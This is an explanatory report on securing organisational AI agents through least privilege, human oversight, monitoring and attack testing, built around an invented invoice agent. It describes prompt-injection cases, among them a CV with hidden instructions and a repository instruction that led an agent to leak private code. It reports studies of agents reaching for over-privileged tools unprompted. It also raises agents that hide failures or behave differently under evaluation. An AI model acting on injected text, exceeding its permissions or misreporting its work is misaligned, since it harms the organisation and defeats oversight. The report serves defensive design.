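# Least privilege, human oversight, monitoring and attack testing for AI systems in organisations

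## What are the four principles, and what are they meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to write and run code, answer customers and process paperwork. Security agencies, standards groups and AI developers tend to give them the same four pieces of advice: restrict what the agent may do (least privilege), have people approve or supervise its actions (human oversight), watch what it does (monitoring), and test it against known attacks (attack testing).

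All four principles are older than language models. Engineers developed them for conventional programs, which follow fixed instructions, and for employees, whom an employer can train and question. An AI agent fits neither case well, because it chooses its steps anew for each task and text it reads along the way can change those steps.

### How an enterprise agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act on a person's behalf by calling tools in a loop. Each time through the loop, the software around the model sends it a long text containing the organisation's standing instructions, a description of the tools, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a single request to other software, such as to read a file, send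 an e-mail or change a record. Ordinary program code carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats.

The model produces text that other software treats as a request to the database. Because the model never accesses the database itself, an organisation can add a check before the software carries out the request.

A working deployment has five parts: the model, the tools it can call, data sources such as mailboxes and databases, the credentials (accounts and keys) that the tools use to log in to other systems, and the person or process that starts the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five other cyber agencies, calls the starting conditions "triggers".

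In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an invoice agent that starts when a new message arrives in the supplier mailbox. The agent reads the message and the attached invoice, looks up the matching purchase order, edits the supplier's record if an address or bank account has changed, and prepares the payment. It uses a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. It makes 2,000 tool calls a day, or about one every 14 seconds over eight working hours, so no one in the department could check each call carefully and still do other work.

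A chatbot given the same invoice returns only text. It might match the invoice to the wrong order, but the ledger stays correct until a clerk believes the answer and enters it. The agent may run on the same model, but its tools and credentials let it enter the wrong match directly into the payment system.

### Four causes of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the AI developer's coding agent handles permissions and lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The engineers had programming in mind, but the list also applies fairly well to office work.

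Overeager action occurs when an agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve, for instance by using a login it happened to find. Suppose a payment fails because the supplier's record is inactive, and the invoice agent reactivates the record. Nobody asked for or authorised that, and someone in purchasing may have had a reason for deactivating the supplier. Such overreach is hard to catch because it isn't hostile and looks like competent problem-solving.

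An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic's engineers give the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. The invoice agent might find two suppliers with nearly the same name and enter a new bank account under the wrong one.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. A stranger can get text to the invoice agent without a password by e-mailing the supplier mailbox.

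Finally, the model might pursue a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. For example, training might leave the invoice agent with a drive to process as many invoices as possible, and it might hide failed matches from staff to keep the count up. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see this cause in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, however, warn that some AI systems have hidden their capabilities or intentions, and that agents may behave differently under evaluation.

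An agent that is too helpful, confused, hijacked or scheming can make exactly the same tool call, such as one that changes a bank account. Anthropic's engineers therefore treat blocking the action as the defence in all four cases. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, similarly defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets a model's bad output do damage, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The root causes it names are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and people decide all three when they set the system up.

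The cause of the harm still affects how good a safeguard has to be. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a control which correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If the invoice agent's errors are more or less random, such a control prevents nearly all of the harm. But a fraudster can keep rewording his message until a version gets through, and then reuse it.

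### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the centre's technical director David C gives an example of prompt injection. A recruiter's system uses a language model to score CVs against the job requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the system to approve it for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden text as an instruction.

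The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, or mark which passages are data. These measures lower the odds of a successful injection, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever reduce them to zero.

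A further difficulty is that agents are supposed to act on some of what they read. If a supplier writes that the invoice quotes the wrong purchase order and gives the right number, the invoice agent should look up the new number. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that whether a new instruction is a useful adjustment or an injection depends on where it came from and how much it changes. The agent can accept a corrected order number from a supplier, but it should not send the money somewhere new solely because whoever wrote the e-mail asked it to. However, an agent's software often has no reliable record of which text came from whom.

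Prompt injection matters most when the agent can do things that the attacker cannot. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone who lacks those permissions leads into using them on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story that Hardy calls "nearly true". A company called Tymshare sold time on its computers and offered users a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to that file because it had permission to write in the directory, and the billing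 information was lost.

The user had no right to touch that file, and every program involved worked as written. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given request. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user without permission for the billing file would have had no token to pass to the compiler.

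The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler because it can edit supplier records, while the person who writes to the supplier mailbox cannot. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they lack the internal separation that solved the problem for Hardy's compiler, and concludes that designers should focus on making attacks less likely and less damaging. David C also suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a task if the organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

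### What each principle is for

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The invoice agent needs access to one mailbox, the purchase orders, the supplier records and the form for preparing payments. It should have no access to the payroll system, and it does not need permission to release the payments it prepares. This principle helps with all four causes, because a missing permission stops both a helpful agent and a hijacked one. It does much less to prevent misuse of access the job requires, such as when an agent that has to edit supplier records edits them wrongly.

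Human oversight means that people approve some actions before they happen, supervise other actions, and can stop the agent. Its most concrete form is the approval gate, where the agent must wait until a person accepts or rejects what it proposes. Oversight works best against overreach and honest mistakes, because the reviewer may know things that the agent does not, such as why purchasing dropped a supplier. It can also catch an injection if the proposed action looks odd to the reviewer, but a request to update a bank account may look routine in a department that updates several a week.

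Monitoring means recording what the agent does and examining the record, either as events happen or afterwards. It relies on an audit log, a protected record of what a system did, when, and on whose authority. Monitoring can detect harm from any of the four causes if the harm leaves a trace that someone or something is looking for. It prevents nothing unless it leads to a blocked action, a halted agent or a reversed payment. It is particularly useful against attackers because they usually need several attempts. David C therefore recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

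Attack testing means running known kinds of attack against the agent, before it goes live and again when it changes, and counting how many succeed. It is aimed at prompt injection. It reveals little about overreach or honest mistakes. To test for those, a tester would need innocent but ambiguous tasks, such as an instruction to tidy up old supplier records that does not specify which ones. Like monitoring, attack testing does not stop harmful actions on its own. It shows whether the other safeguards hold against the attacks tested, and someone then has to fix any that failed.

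### Where the list comes from

The wording of least privilege dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their reasons were that restricted access limits the damage from an accident or error, and that investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason assumes an attacker, which is partly why the principle transfers so easily to AI agents that make mistakes.

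Early forms of the other three principles appear in the same paper, though Saltzer and Schroeder did not group them as a set. Their glossary includes the "prescript", effectively an approval gate, which is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access so that a person can judge whether the access is needed. They discussed keeping records that would reveal a break-in, but doubted that such records could replace prevention, because a clever intruder can alter them. They also cited exercises in which testers tried to break into general-purpose computer systems and found that users could get unauthorised access in all of them. They observed that security is a negative requirement. Proving it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat, which no finite set of test attacks can show.

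The four principles are distilled from several lists of advice. For language models, practitioners most often cite OWASP's ranking of the ten main risks in applications built on them. The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) released in November 2024, ranks prompt injection first. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that the guidance calls for strict limits on what a model can reach and for human approval of high-risk actions. A guide to the ranking by the consultancy Elevate Consult adds clear labels on outside content, checks on output format, and adversarial testing that treats the model as an untrusted user. That summary omits monitoring, but David C's advice pairs limits built into the system's design with logging.

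The broadest list comes from the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, held in Singapore in May 2026. In July, the participating researchers, AI developers and government bodies published ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The table pairs each one with the closest of the four principles.

| Singapore principle | What it asks of an organisation | Nearest of the four |
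|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit the agent to the minimum its current task needs, and adjust the limit as the task changes | Least privilege |
| Traceable identity | Give each agent a verifiable identity and credentials that expire | Least privilege, monitoring |
| Auditability | Keep records from which investigators can reconstruct what the agent did | Monitoring |
| Validated deployment | Set release criteria that fit the agent's autonomy and the sensitivity of its work | Attack testing, in part |
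| Adversarial resilience | Make sure the agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Attack testing |
| Multi-agent stability | Guard against failures that arise between agents | None |
| Runtime assurance | Check that a running agent still behaves as it did at approval | Monitoring |
| Interruptibility | Make sure people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent | Human oversight |
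| Legibility | Make the agent's plans and choices understandable to people | Human oversight, monitoring |
| Human oversight | Require human decisions at set points, according to risk and reversibility | Human oversight |

The match is inexact in places. Validated deployment includes checking whether the agent can do the job at all, which attack testing does not. Multi-agent stability has no counterpart among the four principles. It is not an issue for a single invoice agent, but it would become one as soon as a second agent, such as one that forecasts cash flow, treated the edited supplier records as true.

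The ten were chosen because several developers, standards bodies and governments had independently adopted or recommended them, and the list is presented as exploratory. This agreement is good evidence of what practitioners believe but much weaker evidence that the practices work, particularly as many of the examples are companies' descriptions of their own products.

The ten Singapore principles address agents that someone has compromised or misused, or that malfunction, so they cover overreach, honest mistakes and prompt injection. They do not address agents that work exactly as their engineers built them and effectively pursue misaligned goals, which leaves a model with a goal of its own largely out of scope. Tight permissions would still limit the damage such an agent could do to the supplier records. Approval and testing would help less, because both assume that what the agent shows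 a reviewer or tester is typical of what it does the rest of the time.

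## What does least privilege require when an AI agent holds the permissions?

An administrator can set a conventional payroll program's permissions once, at installation, because its job stays the same. An agent's job changes with every request, so a fixed set of permissions has to cover anything that anyone might ask of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much access that can mean, using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers keep code in projects called repositories.

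The assistant logs in with its user's access token, which works much like a password. One of GitHub's older, broader tokens gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. The remaining access doesn't help the user, but an attacker can exploit it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an agent that read a malicious instruction in a public repository, then collected material from its user's private repositories and published it.

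A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented that attack. But the user's next request may be to fix a program that fails to build, which requires the assistant to write code, and the one after that may concern a different repository. Although a careful user would issue a new token each time, a busy user will issue a broad token and leave it in place.

### Identity, credentials and isolation

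The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents, and its systems reject any agent not on it. If three agents share one login, staff cannot tell from the audit log which one changed a supplier's bank account, and they cannot lock out one agent without locking out the others.

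A separate identity does little good if it carries too much access. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, e-mail and contracts. The company reviewed the agent's permissions only when it deployed the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses that tool to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry the trusted agent's name.

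Many agents work for one person at a time, and the easiest way to set this up is to lend the agent that person's login, as in the GitHub example. Other systems then cannot tell the two apart, and the agent can do everything the person can. Delegation avoids both problems. The agent presents a credential that names both itself and the user it works for, and the receiving system allows only what that user has passed on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces this authority from the user, through the organisation that runs the agent, to the agent, any sub-agents it starts, and finally the tool. In a well-designed system, each party passes on no more authority than it received.

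Suppose a clerk who may view supplier records but not edit them asks the invoice agent to change a bank account. If the records system checks only the agent's permissions, the change goes through, and the clerk has used the agent as a confused deputy. If the agent's credential also names the clerk, the system can check the clerk's permissions and refuse. This doesn't help with most of the agent's work, which is started by incoming e-mails and so has no employee whose permissions the system could check. For that work, the agent's own permissions must be narrow enough that the company can accept a stranger triggering the agent.

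Credentials should also expire. The agencies advise replacing long-lived passwords and keys with credentials that lapse when the job is finished, and issuing the most powerful ones only when the agent needs them. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does not stop an injection that hijacks the agent while its credential is still valid.

Another practice is to check permission at every tool call, which applies the principle Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Some systems check only once, when the agent starts, and reuse the result. In the agencies' example of a customer-support agent, an attacker compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its start-up approval. The attacker can then reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check. Surapani and colleagues place the decision at the tool call because only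 then are the requester, action and record all known. The invoice agent would need 2,000 checks a day, a trivial load for ordinary program code.

Permissions govern what an agent can request from other systems. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach from the machine it runs on. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. If only the files are restricted, a compromised agent can still send anything it can read to an outside server. If only the network is restricted, it can tamper with system files, perhaps including those that hold the network settings. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents with network access off by default and lets them edit files only in the current workspace.

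For the invoice agent, the company could allow connections to the mail server, the purchase orders and the payment system, and block everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also deny it write access to the logs, so that a hijacked agent couldn't delete evidence of its actions. But a sandbox can't block a connection that the agent needs for its job, so if the agent had to reply to suppliers, an attacker could try to make it leak data by e-mail.

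### Five levels of scope

The coarsest way to limit an agent is to decide which tools it can see. A tighter limit makes a tool available only at the step that requires it. An organisation can also restrict the arguments, which are the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a supplier number or an amount. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, an access-control system that supports such rules. For instance, it can check that an e-mail address belongs to a trusted organisation before the agent sends anything to it.

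Limits on the data a tool returns are easy to overlook. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings although it needs only those of the person asking. When an agent hands part of its job to a sub-agent, the agencies want the handover to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

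| Level | Limit on the invoice agent | What the limit stops |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | It can read the supplier mailbox, look up purchase orders, edit supplier records and prepare payments | Opening the payroll system or releasing a payment |
| Need at this step | The editing tool appears only after the agent has matched the invoice to an open purchase order | Editing a record because of an e-mail with no order behind it |
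| Arguments | It can edit only the supplier on that order, and the payment cannot exceed the order's value | Changing the account of a supplier with a similar name, or paying ten times the price |
| Data returned | A lookup returns one supplier's record, without the credit-check notes | Copying the whole supplier list |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that reads scanned invoices gets one attachment, no tools and ten minutes | A hidden instruction in the scan leading the sub-agent to edit a record |

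The limits on arguments probably reduce the risk from this agent the most, but they also take the most work. An administrator can hide the payroll system from the agent in a minute. Capping payments at the value of the order is harder, because somebody has to know that invoices sometimes include freight charges and decide how the agent should handle them.

### Who can write the rules?

The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can declare the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check that declaration against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to review, and that the only statement of its purpose may be a sentence the user has just typed. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a code-hosting site, saying that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and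 write in its comment box but block access to everything else in the user's account, and nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request.

The user might then ask for a summary of the same issue, which requires no write access. The safest option is to clear the text the agent is working from and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent then loses track of what it was doing. If the agent keeps the old text, the software has to derive the new policy with material from strangers in its input.

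In many organisations, no single person knows enough to write the policy. The user knows the job but often doesn't know which permissions it requires. The administrator knows the permissions but never sees the request, and the company that built the agent may not know its customer's systems or rules. A model could propose a policy for each task, but if it reads the same e-mails as the agent, a fraudster can use them to influence the policy as well. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's request, and acknowledge that defenders often don't know that set in advance.

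A rule also has to apply to actions whose effects are clear. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click could open a menu or approve a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the web requests those clicks produce, where the effect of each action is easier to see. The invoice agent is a much easier case because it does one repetitive job with tools that have clear purposes, so the accounts department can write most of its policy in advance. A general-purpose office assistant that takes requests from anyone has no such policy to start from.

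### Agents that use more access than they need

Even a sensible policy leaves an agent some choice of tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents prefer the less powerful tool when it is sufficient. They built 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools that could all complete it. Three tools had ordinary permissions and three had more than the task needed. In one scenario, the agent is asked to change an employee's line manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system with its usual checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database. The researchers also made ordinary tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

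Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most over-privileged choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. No attacker was involved, so this was overreach, like the invoice agent's reactivation of a supplier.

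General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that specifically targeted least privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

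Few organisations can retrain a model, so remedies that don't require retraining are of more practical interest. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They tried a written instruction to follow least privilege and to retry at the same level after an error. They also tried labels that gave each tool's type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest gain in tasks finished without a powerful tool.

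| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Privilege labels halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the agent eventually used one. Typically, the agent tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one. A second call to any ordinary tool would have worked, so the powerful tool was never necessary. Yang and colleagues' measure stops counting once the agent has tried all the ordinary tools, so it understates the problem. Control labels about response times didn't reduce early use in any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered.

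Even with both remedies, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in two scenarios out of five. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but cannot replace it. Without either remedy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure. Failing this way is safer, but someone still has to do the task. Both studies used simulated tools, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested, so current agents may behave differently.

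### Written instructions and enforced limits

Many software teams keep a page of rules in the repository for coding agents to read. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a 278-word file of this kind with a gate, an ordinary program that stood between the agent and a mock service and blocked forbidden requests. Dhuri gave agents small programming tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, for instance by using a route into a service that its documentation said not to use. Some runs had no file, some had the rules file, and others had a neutral file of the same length.

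Dhuri tested three agents against these boundaries after switching off their built-in permission prompts. With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests involved. In seven of the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service.

The experiment cannot show whether the rules file made agents behave better. With only 15 runs per group, it could not confirm or reject any of Dhuri's four predictions about boundaries. An error in the script also put every run with the rules file or with no file behind the gate at three of the four boundaries, which removed the most useful comparison. The one hint of an effect came from OpenCode, an agent running a DeepSeek model. In all five runs without the rules file, it used an access token it had found. In five runs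 with the file, no such token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt. As Dhuri says, five runs are too few to settle the matter.

The file also lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex CLI, which passed 99.0% of hidden tests on its programming tasks without the file and 67.7% with it. Dhuri traces the drop to two rules that conflicted on these tasks. One required an extra safeguard against duplicate requests, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the safeguard and failed tests written for the task without it, while the other three agents followed the task and their scores barely changed.

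The case for enforced limits therefore rests more on how they work than on this experiment. A written rule changes how likely an agent is to make a request, while a gate blocks the request whether the agent misread the rule, ignored it or followed an attacker's instruction instead. Written rules are still useful where a gate cannot distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, such as when an agent has to choose between two tools it is permitted to use.

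### Setting the limits automatically

Software might be able to set permissions for each task if people cannot write a policy for every one. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that sets an agent's permissions from the text of its task. A fixed limit restricts each department's agents to the permissions that department might need. Within that limit, a small language model reads the task and predicts which of 15 permissions it requires. Fixed rules then remove certain dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending e-mail outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both.

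Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks from an invented company and tested it on another 100, weighting each permission from one to three according to its risk. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, the department ceilings removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure, and the ceilings and the model together removed 84.4%. Few careful companies would give every agent every permission, so the fairer comparison is with the ceilings alone, where the model removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

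Together, the ceilings and the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of the test tasks. At that rate, an accounts department with 300 invoices a day would have about 70 to sort out by hand. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants must be correct on average. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose Anthropic model that Noyan tried in place of the small model, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted surplus permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. The exposure figures count wrongly withheld permissions as gains, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

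The rules against dangerous combinations of permissions did worse when Noyan removed the model and applied them to whole departments. In the data department, they blocked 28 of 90 legitimate tasks. The blocked tasks needed web access and never used an uploaded file, but the department's ceiling included both permissions, so the rule removed web access. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but the study did not test this.

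Another weakness of letting a model read the task is that an attacker who can influence the task description can obtain extra permissions, as Noyan acknowledges. To prevent this, the invoice agent's company would have to base the permissions on the type of job, "process an incoming invoice", and keep the text of the e-mail away from the model that grants them.

Ji and colleagues avoid this problem in SEAGENT with fixed rules about where information comes from. Someone labels each tool and data source, for instance by how sensitive it is and whether its content comes unfiltered from outside, and SEAGENT tracks how information flows between them. One rule stops unfiltered outside text from causing a change to anything moderately or highly sensitive. The researchers tested SEAGENT on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that include prompt injections.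 Attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAGENT.

On a different benchmark, made up of harmless tasks, SEAGENT wrongly flagged none of the tasks that involved one or two tools and 5.13% of those that involved three or more. In a separate test with its memory component switched on, SEAGENT made 68.29% of tool calls correctly on average, against 72.97% for an undefended agent. The whole shortfall came from two-tool tasks, where SEAGENT scored 50.00% and the undefended agent 74.39%. Someone also has to do the labelling. Ji and colleagues had a model draft the labels and people correct them. An omission can be serious, because SEAGENT allows any action that no rule covers. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, where a system refuses anything not explicitly permitted.

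Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to, but Yang and colleagues found that agents do so unprompted. A more basic problem is that the rule about outside text would stop the invoice agent from doing its job, because every change it makes to a supplier record begins with an e-mail from outside. The company could label the supplier mailbox as trusted, but that would remove the protection from the mailbox a fraudster is most likely to write to. It could instead have SEAGENT ask a person each time, but reviewers who face many such requests tend to pay less attention to each.

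CaMeL, a design from 2025, has the agent write a short program for the task before it acts. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that ordinary security analysis can then trace where each piece of data would go and check whether the plan fits the user's goal. The approach assumes that the agent's tools have clearly defined functions, so it would suit the invoice agent better than an agent that works by clicking on a screen.

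Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extra permission draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it, and the budget refills over time. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A permission uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a combination of permissions that the organisation has forbidden. If the agent already has a fraction φ of that combination, the amount used is multiplied by 1/(1−φ).

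One such forbidden combination has three elements: content from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send them outside. An agent with one of the three pays 1.5 times the basic price and an agent with two pays three times the basic price, but no agent can buy the third, whatever its budget. Giving a permission back doesn't reset the count, because what the agent read earlier may still be in its context. The scheme as a whole is untested, although the experiment with privilege labels tested one part of it, showing the agent what each choice would cost. The invoice agent would break the rule from the start, because it reads strangers' e-mail, sees bank details and edits records.

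### Harm that needs no extra permission

The company could try to comply by splitting the work between two agents. One would read the mail and pass on a few fixed fields, and the other would update the supplier records without seeing the e-mail. Instructions hidden in the e-mail would then not reach the agent that updates the records. But if one of the fields is a new bank account number, the fraudster's number would still end up in the records.

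Parisel argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) that permissions which look harmless when each agent is considered alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the invoice agent edits supplier records, and a separate agent reads the account numbers in them and releases payments. A review of each agent's permissions would pass them both, because neither can both change an account number and send money to that account, but together they can.

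Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a place that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the arrows whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the company. The score is higher when the two agents' access lies further apart in the organisation. It is 1/2 if the resources they can touch have nothing in common below the top of the organisation chart, 1/8 if they share a division one level down, and a quarter of the previous value for each further level. The score can double if the resources are sensitive. A reviewer then follows the arrows from an agent and considers everything it could affect. The method helps reviewers find risky pairs of agents, but Parisel offers no evidence on how well the scores predict real incidents.

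Least privilege cannot prevent a harmful action that uses a permission the job requires. A fraudster who has seen a genuine invoice can quote an open purchase order, name the right supplier and ask for payment to a new account. The invoice agent can stay within every limit in its table of five levels and still enter the fraudster's account number, because updating bank details is part of its work. The limits would also not stop an honest mistake, such as misreading a digit in a scanned invoice.

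Repetition creates a similar problem. A check that assesses each tool call separately would allow an agent to make forty bank account changes in an afternoon, which is not routine, because each change is routine on its own. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. A simple daily cap on edits would help, but it would cause delays in a week when many suppliers change banks.

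The company can also change the agent's job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and editing a supplier's bank details is risky and sensitive. The invoice agent could draft the change, and a clerk could phone the supplier on a number already on file before entering it. The agent would no longer need permission to edit bank details, but several times a week a supplier would have to wait for a clerk to call.

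## Which actions should need a person's approval, and who decides?

If a clerk has to enter every change of bank details, the invoice agent can no longer make those changes. An approval gate is less restrictive, because the agent still fills in the change and the clerk only has to accept or reject it. With 2,000 tool calls a day, the company can't require approval for all of them, so it has to decide which other actions need it.

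### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent by approving actions beforehand, by watching it work and interrupting it, or by checking a batch of finished work later. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend control points at all these stages, and a way to reverse the agent's actions.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it asks only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it never asks, though staff may audit its work afterwards.

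Many software developers combine these forms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent as it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited participants largely through professional contacts and social media.

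Live supervision suits a short task with a user already at the screen, but nobody will watch the invoice agent for eight hours. Reviewing its actions afterwards takes much less time, since a clerk can scan fifty address changes in one sitting. However, this review comes too late for anything the company can't undo.

### How three products ask for approval

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes three kinds of safeguard, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent asked the user to confirm before it completed a purchase or sent an e-mail. On sensitive sites, such as e-mail services, it worked only while the user supervised, and paused if the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks, including banking transactions.

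Without these safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes on 100 typical tasks. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an e-mail to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

However, the model had to recognise when a step needed confirmation. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% for the product that took over Operator's browsing, and 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI believes flaws in the test made the 91.0% figure too low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages on a revised test, and 94% for general confirmations.

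Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets the developer choose which actions need a person's approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of an assistant that books leave. The assistant looks up an employee's remaining days automatically. Before it books, changes or cancels leave, it shows the employee the details to accept or reject.

The alternative, return of control, lets the employee edit the request as well as approve it. The agent fills in the request and passes it to the company's own application, which shows it to the employee as a form and then carries out the final version. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date. The application has to check the edited request, because the agent may have approved three days of leave against a balance of five before the employee changed the three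 to 100.

AWS closed this version of Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026. Its replacement, AgentCore, offers an equivalent pause in which the agent sends a request to the customer's code and waits for the result, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*.

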